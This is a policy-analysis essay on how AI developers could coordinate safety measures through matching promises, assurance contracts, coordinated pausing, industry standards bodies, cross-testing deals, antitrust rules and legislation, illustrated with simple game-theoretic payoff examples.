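Outsiders could more easily tell if OpenAI used its clause than if Anthropic used one of its current ones, because OpenAI has promised to announce an adjustment. Anthropic could improve a safeguard to match a competitor's without giving the reason, and outsiders could not tell from the improvement alone that the commitment had caused it.

Anthropic's promises to delay probably did not apply when it introduced them. That same month, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached even the old policy's lower threshold for automating AI research, although it found this increasingly hard to rule out. The changelog in the July version lists policy revisions but no use of the commitments, though the policy doesn't require Anthropic to record that there.

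Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz predicted that it would make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. The Future of Life Institute found retreats from pause pledges at other developers. These retreats are consistent with those worries, but they don't show that Anthropic's rewrite was the cause.

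In the second half of 2026, OpenAI instead became stricter. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes how the company paused some internal training and held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and stronger evidence during training that its models behave as intended. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

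A safety case is similar to the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. But OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards from the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack explains them better than Anthropic's policy does. Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic on evaluators was a clearer case of upward matching, though he made it in a public statement rather than under OpenAI's framework.

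OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards but still reserves the right to weaken them. It was rewriting the framework in August, and the new text could remove that right, keep it, or add a promise to match rivals' stronger safeguards. The November requirements slow OpenAI down, so a faster competitor with weaker safeguards would test whether OpenAI would use that right. If OpenAI keeps its 2025 wording and relaxes the requirements in response, it will have to say so publicly.

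## How does a promise to match change the decision to go first?

A developer that goes first may pay for a safeguard that no rival adopts. A rival's promise to match reduces this risk, but how much depends on how likely the rival is to keep its word.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joining a scheme lowers a developer's payoff by 6, and each developer that joins raises both developers' payoffs by 4. If A joins alone it gets −2, so it stays out. But if B has made a binding promise to join whenever A does, A gets 2 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. B also gets 2, whereas without the promise neither would join and B would get 0.

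Now suppose B matches only with probability *m*. Joining is then worth this much to A:

4 + 4*m* − 6

This is above zero when *m* is above 0.5. The threshold would be 0.25 at a cost of 5 and 0.75 at a cost of 7, so A needs more confidence that B will match when the safeguard costs more.

The calculation assumes that B never joins unless A does. If B has a chance *n* of joining anyway, A gets 4*n* by staying out, and joining is better only when the pull-along effect, *m* − *n*, is greater than 0.5.

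### How conditions lower the odds

Once A has joined, B gets 2 for keeping its promise and 4 for breaking it. A should therefore count on B only if B would also lose more than 2 by breaking the promise, for example because customers or staff would leave.

Real promises also come with conditions. The clause on individual safeguards in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, makes matching depend on strong evidence, comparable cost and a significant effort. Suppose B has made such a promise, and A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B will get the evidence, an 80 per cent chance that B's costs will be low enough and a 75 per cent chance that B's effort will succeed. If each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, *m* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.48. A would lose 0.08 on average by joining, even though each condition looks reasonable by itself.

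If A publishes enough detail to raise the chance of strong evidence to 95 per cent, *m* rises to 0.57 and joining is worth 0.28. Publishing working code might also reduce B's costs. Anthropic likewise writes that commitments like its own may help prevent a race to the bottom if other developers "invest in legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously.

B might also withdraw the promise before A can use it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider giving personal views, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. If A's safeguard takes two years to build and there is a 15 per cent chance each year that B withdraws the promise, *m* falls from 0.57 to about 0.41, and A is better off not starting.

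Employees could make a broken promise easier to detect. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and says it won't impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections would help most with a clear breach, because an employee would find it much harder to show that an effort to match a competitor was not "significant".

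### Two promises and no first move

The earlier launch example shows how much a firm promise can be worth. With a 20 per cent chance of visible failure and a 40 per cent chance that others would join, launching a testing programme was worth 13.2 and waiting was worth 13.5. If a promise binds the rivals firmly enough to raise the chance of their joining to 90 per cent, launching is worth

0.8 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 15) − 0.2 × 30 − 20 = 47.2

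Each extra ten percentage points adds 6.8, so even a fairly weak promise would have changed a decision this close.

A promise to match doesn't oblige anyone to start. A developer can keep it without ever acting if no rival acts first. Suppose A and B have both promised to match in the prisoner's dilemma, and each thinks the other is 40 per cent likely to follow through. Starting has an expected payoff of −0.4, so both wait without breaking their promises.

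More trust doesn't fully solve this. At 75 per cent, starting is worth 1, but a developer that lets its rival start and then matches it gets 2, so each would still prefer to go second. The launch example has the same problem. A developer that promises to match gives its rivals a better reason to launch, and may then decide to wait for them. Once it thinks somebody else is more than about 52 per cent likely to launch, waiting is worth more than 47.2.

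### Matching part of a contribution

Matching can be partial. *Understanding Collective Action* (Guttman 1978) models contributions to a public good in two steps. People first declare how much they will add for each unit that others give, and then make their own basic contributions. If everyone is identical and has perfect information, the model predicts that they will provide a Pareto optimal amount of the good (no change could make one person better off without making another worse off) without anyone forcing them to contribute. The idea is close to Varian's subsidies, where each contributor pays part of the other's cost.

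AI developers differ and know little about each other's costs. They would also need a way to hold one another to the rates they declared.

Even with a binding promise, B may offer only just enough to get A to start. Suppose B alone sets a rate, and promises half a unit of a safeguard for every unit A adopts. If A adopts one unit, it gets 4 × 1.5 − 6, which is 0, so any rate above half is enough to persuade it. B gets 4 × 1.5 − 6 × 0.5, or 3, compared with 2 if it matched in full. A selfish B would therefore choose a rate just above half and take nearly all the gain. But if B thinks A's cost is 6 and it is really 7, A needs a rate above three quarters and won't start.

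Guttman later tested his approach in the laboratory and found, in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, that it explained the results better than the conventional theory, in which each person takes everyone else's contribution as fixed. People's contributions reinforced each other, and the total fell at first and then rose.

### How often do people match without a promise?

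Many people match a first mover even when they have promised nothing. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) analysed the choices of 106 people who played eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma online, in which one player moved first and the other responded. Everyone played both roles, and as second mover each person said how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. They did not learn the results until the end, and one randomly chosen game determined their pay.

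| Second mover's plan | Average share |
|---|---|
| Never cooperate | 45% |
| Cooperate only if the first mover does | 38% |
| Always cooperate | 12% |
| Do the opposite of the first mover | 5% |

So about 50 per cent of second movers would cooperate after the first mover cooperated, and about 17 per cent after it defected. If B behaved like this in the basic table, *m* would be 0.5 and *n* would be 0.17. A would get 0 by joining and 0.68 by staying out, so it would be right not to go first even though B would match half the time.

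The share of conditional cooperators (the 38 per cent) depended on the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues raised the second mover's gain from defecting against a cooperator, from 20 to 60 per cent of what mutual cooperation paid. In the four games where cooperation created a small surplus, the share fell from 44 to 27 per cent in one pair and from 48 to 35 per cent in the other. In the other four games it fell by only three or four points, which could be chance. People were also more likely to match when defecting would hurt the first mover more.

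Few people matched reliably. Only 13 per cent cooperated conditionally in all eight games, another 13 per cent always defected, and the rest changed plans at least once. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with students and got much the same result. Between 28 and 48 per cent of the students cooperated conditionally, depending on the game.

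In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 public-goods experiments with more than 7,000 individual observations and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. The share of conditional cooperators was similar across experiments with different payoffs, as Gächter and colleagues acknowledge. But those experiments used different groups of people, so they are a weaker test of how payoffs affect behaviour than having the same person play several games.

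We can infer little about AI companies from the percentages themselves, because these companies deal with each other for years and answer to investors. Baader and colleagues attribute much of the matching to concern for the other player, and estimate that about two thirds of second movers in a follow-up laboratory study put real weight on the other player's earnings. A company would probably need another reason to match. The effect of temptation seems more likely to carry over to companies. If it does, a rival's promise to match an expensive limit on training deserves less trust than its promise to match a cheap test.

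### The threat to quit

Downward matching affects developers that have already joined. Suppose A and B are both in the scheme and get 2 each. A would get 4 by quitting if B stayed, but 0 if B quit too. A therefore stays if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to quit in response.

B's threat to quit is more credible than its promise to join. After A has quit, B gets −2 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it would be in B's interest to carry out the threat.

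The right to leave can also make it easier to start. Suppose the payoffs come once a year for five years. A joins alone for the first year, and B then either joins for the other four or never joins. If A can't leave, it loses 10 if B never joins and gains 6 if B does, so going first is worthwhile only if B is at least 62.5 per cent likely to join. If A can leave after the first year, it loses only 2 if B doesn't join, and a 25 per cent chance of B joining is enough. B also has more reason to join, because its free benefit disappears when A leaves.

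Fudenberg and Koh use an extreme form of downward matching, in which firms respond to any departure from pacing by racing forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, racing together is the worst outcome either firm can face in any equilibrium, so no other believable threat could sustain permanent pacing where this one fails. They prove this for a wide range of profit functions.

The threat works less well if B is slow to notice. If A can quit for a year before B finds out, A gets 4 in that year and nothing afterwards, compared with 2 a year for staying. Ignoring discounting, the threat then deters A only if A looks more than two years ahead. If B takes two years to notice, A has to look more than four years ahead.

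### A third developer that never joins

With a third developer, it matters a lot whose behaviour triggers the clause. Suppose C never joins, and each participant still gives up 6 to provide every developer with 4.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both stay | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A quits and B stays | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| A and B both quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B still do better with their arrangement than without it, even though C free-rides. If each has said it will quit only when the other does, both have reason to stay.

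Suppose instead that each has reserved the right to quit when any rival lacks the safeguard. C lacks it, so the condition is already met. If the clauses operate automatically, A and B both quit at once and everyone gets 0. If they are optional, A may still quit because it fears that B will. When A thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that B will quit because of C, A expects to lose by staying, so it quits first. B can reason in the same way, and the arrangement can collapse even though A and B both wanted to keep it.

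A single careless rival can trigger OpenAI's clause, but its conditions, especially the one about overall risk, could stop a slide like this early if OpenAI applied them strictly.

If a promise applies only when every relevant rival is careful, as Anthropic's on overall caution does, a careless third developer can also prevent upward matching. Suppose a developer with such a promise has four relevant rivals, including A. If A is careful and each of the other three has an independent 60 per cent chance of being careful, the promise has only about a 22 per cent chance of applying, so A's going first has little effect until nearly all the others have acted.

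### The warning from price matching

Shops also promise to match their rivals, usually on price. Economists have long warned that these promises can keep prices high, even though they sound good for customers.

Suppose two shops each pay £300 for a television and sell it for £400, and 100 customers split evenly between them. Each shop makes £5,000. If one cut its price to £380 and won every customer, it would make £8,000. But if the other has promised to match any price, the customers stay evenly split and the shop that cut its price makes only £4,000. So neither shop cuts its price, and the promise to match lower prices keeps the price at £400. This is a theoretical possibility, and real guarantees may also attract bargain hunters or show that a shop has low costs.

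Something similar could happen with safeguards when a developer goes first to stand out from its rivals. Suppose a safeguard costs 6 to adopt and mostly protects the public, so that each adoption is worth only 1 to each developer. A developer that adopts it alone wins business worth 6, with 2 coming from its rival and 4 from new customers. If both adopt it, neither takes business from the other, and they share the 4 from new customers.

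| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts alone | 1 | −1 |
| Both adopt | −2 | −2 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 |

Without a promise, A adopts the safeguard and B prefers not to follow. If B binds itself to match, A would lose 2 by going first, so it doesn't. B is then 1 better off because of a promise it never has to keep, and the public doesn't get the safeguard.

The effect of a promise to match therefore depends on why a developer would go first. The promise helps if the developer is afraid of bearing the burden alone, but it can discourage a developer that hopes to win customers by being the only careful company. That fear is the main issue with pacing, whereas the hope of winning customers could apply to a safeguard that hospitals or banks would pay extra for. The comparison with shops is also limited in practice, because a customer can show a shop a rival's advertisement and demand the lower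 price, but can't easily demand that an AI company copy a rival's internal controls.

### Choosing what rivals have to match

If B has promised to match, A can impose a cost on B by going first. Suppose A already has most of the equipment for a safeguard, so adopting it would cost A 1 but cost B 9. Each adoption gives both developers 4. If A adopts and B has to match, A gets 7 and B gets −1. If only A adopts, A gets 3 and B gets 4. Holding B to its promise therefore leaves A 4 better off and B 5 worse off.

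The cost condition in Anthropic's clause protects the company from this but makes it less likely to match. The condition doesn't specify how to compare companies of different sizes. The same $100 million security system would take 1 per cent of a developer's revenue if it earns $10 billion a year and 10 per cent if it earns $1 billion. If both companies had such a clause, the larger one could choose safeguards that are easy for it to afford but hard for the smaller one.

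A first mover may also favour measures that rivals can see over measures that work better. Suppose each developer gains 3.5 for every developer that adopts one safeguard, and B is 90 per cent likely to notice and match it. Another safeguard yields 4.5 per adopter, but it is internal, so B is only 30 per cent likely to match it. Each costs 6 to adopt. A's expected net gain is 3.5 × 1.9 − 6 = 0.65 from the first and 4.5 × 1.3 − 6 = −0.15 from the second, so A adopts the weaker one. Published policies and named partnerships are easy to see, so they could spread even when internal monitoring would do more.

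Outside reviewers could reduce this bias by confirming that an internal measure exists and works. Anthropic says it will work towards public reviews of its risk reports by outsiders who have no financial interest in the company and see lightly redacted versions. Until then, it must complete an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

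A developer can also hide a good safeguard so that nobody copies it. In the example where A wants to stand out, A could show the safeguard to large customers under a confidentiality agreement and say nothing in public. It might well have a legitimate security reason for this, since describing some defences helps attackers get round them. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether A was keeping the safeguard secret for security or for commercial advantage.

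If a developer's promise to match takes effect only when it has strong evidence, the developer can avoid matching by not looking for any. Anthropic's clause on individual safeguards does not require the company to search for better ones. A stronger clause would require the developer to compare its safeguards with its rivals' at fixed intervals and publish the comparison.

### What the record could confirm

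The record of AI developers could test several of these predictions. The table gives one result that would support each and one that would count against it.

| Prediction | Support | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Upward promises change behaviour | Anthropic adopts rivals' better safeguards sooner than developers without such a clause | It takes just as long as they do |
| Cost and visibility affect what rivals match | Developers mostly match cheap, public measures | They match expensive internal controls just as often |
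| A careless rival can unravel safeguards | OpenAI announces weaker requirements after such a rival's release, and others then weaken theirs | OpenAI and the others keep their requirements |
| Fear of copying leads to secrecy | Developers publish less about their safeguards as matching clauses spread | They publish as much or more |

None of these results would be decisive alone, because a shared shock, such as the attack on Hugging Face or a price war, can also change several companies' safeguards at once.

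Williams and Freund's worry about Anthropic's rewrite is specific enough to check, because it concerns companies that weaken their commitments "without adequate countermeasures". A company that dropped a promise to pause, cited Anthropic and offered nothing in return would fit that prediction, but one that began to publish detailed risk reports after dropping the promise would not fit it very well.

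Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is the clearest upward match so far, but it isn't evidence that promises to match encourage first moves, because Anthropic had already committed itself. The pledge does fit the second prediction, because OpenAI matched the visible part (naming evaluators) more closely than the access inside the company. Better evidence that such promises encourage first moves would be a case where a developer adopted an expensive safeguard after a rival had promised to match it, especially if the developer's plans before the promise showed that it would not have gone ahead alone.

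## Can developers start together instead?

Two developers that have promised to match each other can still each wait for the other to go first. An assurance contract lets them start together. It is a pledge that binds its signers only once enough others have signed, so a developer that signs early doesn't risk having to adopt the safety measure alone.

### A contract for five developers

Suppose a safety scheme works only if at least four of five developers take part. If it works, every developer gains 10, including one that stayed out. Each member gives up 6 whether or not the scheme works, so a developer that joined alone would lose 6.

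The five could instead sign a contract that takes effect only when four have signed. The table shows what developer A would get.

| How many of the other four sign | A stays out | A signs | A signs, and failure pays signers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Signing the ordinary contract can't leave A below 0. But if A expects at most two others to sign, it expects to gain nothing, and in practice signing takes lawyers and some effort. So five developers that all expect the contract to fail could leave it unsigned, even though each wants it to succeed.

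The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises to pay everyone who signs if too few others do. With a payment of 1, as in the last column, A gains by signing even when it expects failure. The same is true of every other developer, so expecting failure no longer causes it. The organiser, which might be a foundation or a government, would pay at most 3 in this example, and nothing if the contract took effect.

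The payment doesn't stop free riding. If A expects all four of the others to sign, it gets 10 by staying out and 4 by signing, so each developer would prefer to stay out while the others sign. A threshold of five would solve this, because no developer could then benefit from the scheme without signing. Signing would be A's best choice whatever the others did, which is what "dominant" means in Tabarrok's title. But any one developer could then block the scheme by not signing.

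The organiser could also limit the benefits to participants, as an information exchange can. This isn't possible with pacing, because a company that keeps racing still benefits from whatever safety the others' restraint brings.

### When one developer is essential

A threshold depends only on how many developers sign, but some signatures matter more than others. Suppose E leads the industry, and the scheme is worth only 5 to each developer without E. If the other four sign before E decides and E then refuses, the contract takes effect and each of the four loses 1.

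They can protect themselves by agreeing to start only if E signs. If E refuses, everyone gets 0. But this gives E a veto, which it may have good reason to use. If E, as the leader, would lose 12 instead of 6 by slowing down, joining would leave it 2 worse off.

The other four would each gain 4 if E joined, so they could compensate E for joining. If each gave E 0.6, E would come out 0.4 ahead and each of the others 3.4 ahead. The compensation might be money or a looser limit for the leader. But a looser limit makes the scheme less useful, and companies that pay a competitor to hold back its product can expect antitrust scrutiny.

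In the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies made a much looser conditional request. They asked governments to build an international framework for a joint slowdown before anyone slowed down.

Employees can't bind their employers, and a company could employ hundreds of the signers and keep racing. Still, the petition showed each developer that many people at its rivals would welcome a joint slowdown. That information is useful in a stag hunt, where the obstacle is doubt about what the others will do.

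### Coordinated pausing

A developer could also agree in advance to stop when somebody finds a particular danger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out a scheme of this kind in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to any already on sale, and holds back related research.
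3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme reduces what a developer loses by admitting that its model is dangerous. If it paused alone, its rivals would overtake it, whereas if they all stop too, it loses revenue but keeps its position relative to them.

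On the other hand, each member also has to pause when another company fails a test. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and their models are similar enough that one failure makes everyone pause. Each member's chance of having to pause that year rises from 10 to about 41 per cent. A company that expects to pass its own tests may find that hard to accept.

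Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make developers stop.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
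| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

They like voluntary pausing least, because nobody can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI did something close to it in 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. Each company paused under its own rules, and neither pause obliged the other company to do anything.

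A pausing agreement is the version closest to an assurance contract, and it could also bind nobody until enough developers have signed. Its weakness is that a company can break the agreement and pay the penalty. If working through a pause would earn the company $500 million and the penalty is $200 million, it would still gain $300 million by continuing. For this reason, Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

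They favour the mutual auditor as the best compromise between what would work and what developers might accept. One organisation would test every developer's models by the same standard, and its contracts would allow it to tell all the developers when any model failed. They name ARC Evals, now METR, as the only organisation that seemed able to do this in 2023.

METR now has a team at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, but it is not yet a mutual auditor. Anthropic's terms stop METR's team there from sharing its work even with METR's other staff. A mutual auditor needs permission to disclose at least that a model has failed, and the companies would have to write that permission into new contracts.

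Any version of a joint pause gives some companies a reason to cheat. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back, and that a lagging company might want one to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then leap ahead when it ended. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they rely on plausible reasoning because nobody had tried such a scheme.

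### The planned standards authority

The most ambitious joint body under way in 2026 would write standards but not limit the pace of development. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces it to a July proposal by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI companies copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from that month that the Trump administration was also considering a watchdog modeled on FINRA.

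The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay. The essay therefore can't have started the talks, though it may have sped them up.

The companies at first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's fuller account in Chinese of the same leak, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies, which had been waiting for the government to act, to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

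The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three would go ahead without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As 李 describes the plan, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
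- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, alongside the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group was considering people to run the authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and President Biden's former science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on its lists.

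Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open-source models, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would decide which models qualified.

That leaves out much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. An AI developer that left the planned authority could keep selling its models unless customers or governments required membership. The nuclear operators' institute also had a regulator's backing.

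An aggregator site reported in October that the authority had formally launched. None of the three companies appears to have announced this, so as of early December it is safer to treat the authority as still only planned.

The six companies that had signed the White House Accord had meanwhile taken on common deadlines. Officials met them on 3 December, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement that followed. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

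A shared deadline is a simple way for developers to start together, because nobody has to go first and outsiders can see who is late. Unlike an assurance contract, though, it gives a company no promise that the others will also act by then. The minimum standards could also turn out to be very low.

Developers could end up with too many joint bodies. The Frontier Model Forum already exists, and in June OpenAI backed another, the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. These bodies could divide the work sensibly, but each developer could also join whichever one has the weakest requirements. 李 quotes a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create one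 in response to public worry.

### The cross-testing talks

OpenAI and Anthropic also tried to turn their 2025 tests of each other's models into a longer-term arrangement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a draft of a legally binding agreement under which each company would look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour in the other's models, through the interface customers use. Neither would keep the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the draft excluded unreleased models, and that the companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year.

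That deal was modest. It could have embarrassed each company but not delayed a launch, because the models were already on sale. The contract was probably most useful for settling what each side could do with what it learned, because a competitor could use test results to improve its own models.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Rai wrote on 22 September that the companies were still negotiating. But Rai relies on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which places the talks in the "recent past", before the summer's security incidents. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage, though neither company appears to have confirmed that. It seems fairly likely that they came close but did not sign.

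If so, fear of going first can't have been the main obstacle, since the contract would have bound both companies at once. They may have disagreed about the terms or had more urgent things to do. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which scrutiny of one laboratory by another was among the least popular proposals, although more respondents agreed with it than disagreed. Respondents from AI laboratories seemed to like it more than academics did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

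### What antitrust law allows

Starting together carries a legal risk that starting alone doesn't, because it requires competitors to agree. American and European law prohibit companies from making agreements that restrict competition. American courts generally treat a deal to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it was reasonable, but they weigh the harms and benefits of most other agreements.

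Suppose two developers each plan to release a new model in March. If one warns the other about a jailbreak, both can still release in March, and customers may get safer products. If they agree to wait until September, customers get nothing new from either for six months, and neither company loses sales to the other by waiting. The agreement restrains competition even if both sincerely want the time for testing.

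Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, warn that American courts may not excuse an anticompetitive scheme even if it serves the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such a defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Common standards carry more legal risk than warnings but less than output limits. They are usually lawful, but the risk grows if the companies that write them use them to shut out competitors. Sharing information can also become risky if it includes release dates or training plans, because companies could then slow down together without an explicit agreement.

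Fudenberg and Koh's explanation of how firms could keep to a safe pace is much like economists' explanation of how cartels survive, in which members watch each other's prices or output and punish anyone who cheats. So the openness that would make a joint slowdown believable is also the kind that a competition authority would examine most closely.

Alaga and Schuett suggest some ways to reduce the danger. Developers could each commit to pause without discussing it with the others, and an auditor could pass on news of a failed test so that competitors don't have to talk to each other. Developers should also avoid retaliating against companies that stay out. This advice would help, but American courts have found conspiracies in which competitors coordinated through a middleman. Avoiding retaliation also removes one of the few ways to pressure a company that refuses to join.

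OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether AI companies need the government's permission to coordinate. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that companies can coordinate on the pace of development. Both could be right, because a joint slowdown would limit the companies' output in a way that a standards body would not.

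An administration can promise not to prosecute developers for coordinating, but private parties can still bring antitrust cases, and four developers already face a lawsuit over alleged collusion. Only a change in the law would reliably protect the companies from both prosecution and private lawsuits.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed such a change. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. As Claims Journal describes it, the exemption covers only information sharing. It would therefore protect the kind of cooperation that is already the least risky, but not Amodei's joint slowdown.

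One unnamed source told Bloomberg in September that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* shows that negotiators were still settling the defence bill's contents in late November. It is uncertain whether the final text will include the exemption.

### Is it a cartel?

Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the largest developers of forming a cartel. The worry is reasonable even if the large developers have good motives. A fixed cost, such as a certified audit, takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, so a standard that applies equally to everyone can still drive small companies out of the market.

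李 reports a similar concern that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry and leave some competitors, especially open-source developers, with little say in the standards. Coordinated pausing would be even harder on open-source developers. Alaga and Schuett say that developers in a pausing scheme should not release frontier models openly, because nobody can withdraw a model once other people have copies.

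OpenAI publicly defends working with its rivals by arguing that companies in other industries have long cooperated on safety. Lehane gave airlines as an example. The comparison works well for sharing reports of accidents and near misses, but less well for limits on development, since airlines that exchange safety reports still compete on routes and fares.

The founders could also point out that Meta and most open-source developers would escape the first round of assessments, so the burden would fall on the founders. But those developers would then have no say in rules that might later bind them. The accusation would be much less convincing if the authority gave outsiders a vote on standards, published its reasons and based its fees on revenue. A simple test is whether the founders would still want the standard if it slowed them down but not their smaller competitors.

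### Would a law work better?

A law can bind companies that would never sign an agreement. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 2 would outweigh the gain from staying out if every offender were caught, so no developer would have to trust another or go first. If the government catches only a quarter of offenders, the fine has to be more than 8.

A law also deals with the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to comply with it have not made an agreement with one another.

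Several governments had moved in this direction by late 2026, as the table shows.

| Place | Main requirements | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Safety framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits of compliance | Audits begin in 2028 |
| United States (FRONTIER Act) | Risk plans, incident reports and independent verification | Proposed |
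| Australia | Security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports | Announced, with no draft law |

Tam describes the state laws in *United States* and notes that none of the federal proposals has passed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Whether a federal law would help depends on its details. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that an earlier draft provided for audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The maximum penalty over a full year would be $365 million, or 3.65 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion. That might be enough to make a company accept an audit, but probably not to make it give up a model worth several times as much.

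For three years, the same draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. Kasanmascheff reports that a revised outline Representative Lori Trahan published in November would instead set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. A federal minimum would still allow a state to go first, much as California did.

However, national laws apply only within a country's borders. Australia's rules would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate there, and a new regulator would enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The rules could therefore cover foreign companies that no American scheme has persuaded to join. But Australia's market is smaller than America's, so a developer could leave it more easily, and a single country can't limit the pace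 of AI development worldwide.

Politics may speed things up. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They say it is still unclear what Congress will do.

The earlier comparison of launching and waiting showed that the prospect of a law can also make developers slower to act. But lawmakers need an existing practice to require. Voluntary frameworks came before the laws that demand them, and nobody has yet settled what an embedded evaluator should see. A law written before anyone had tried the practice might require a poor version of it, and Congress would be much slower than a standards body to correct the mistake.

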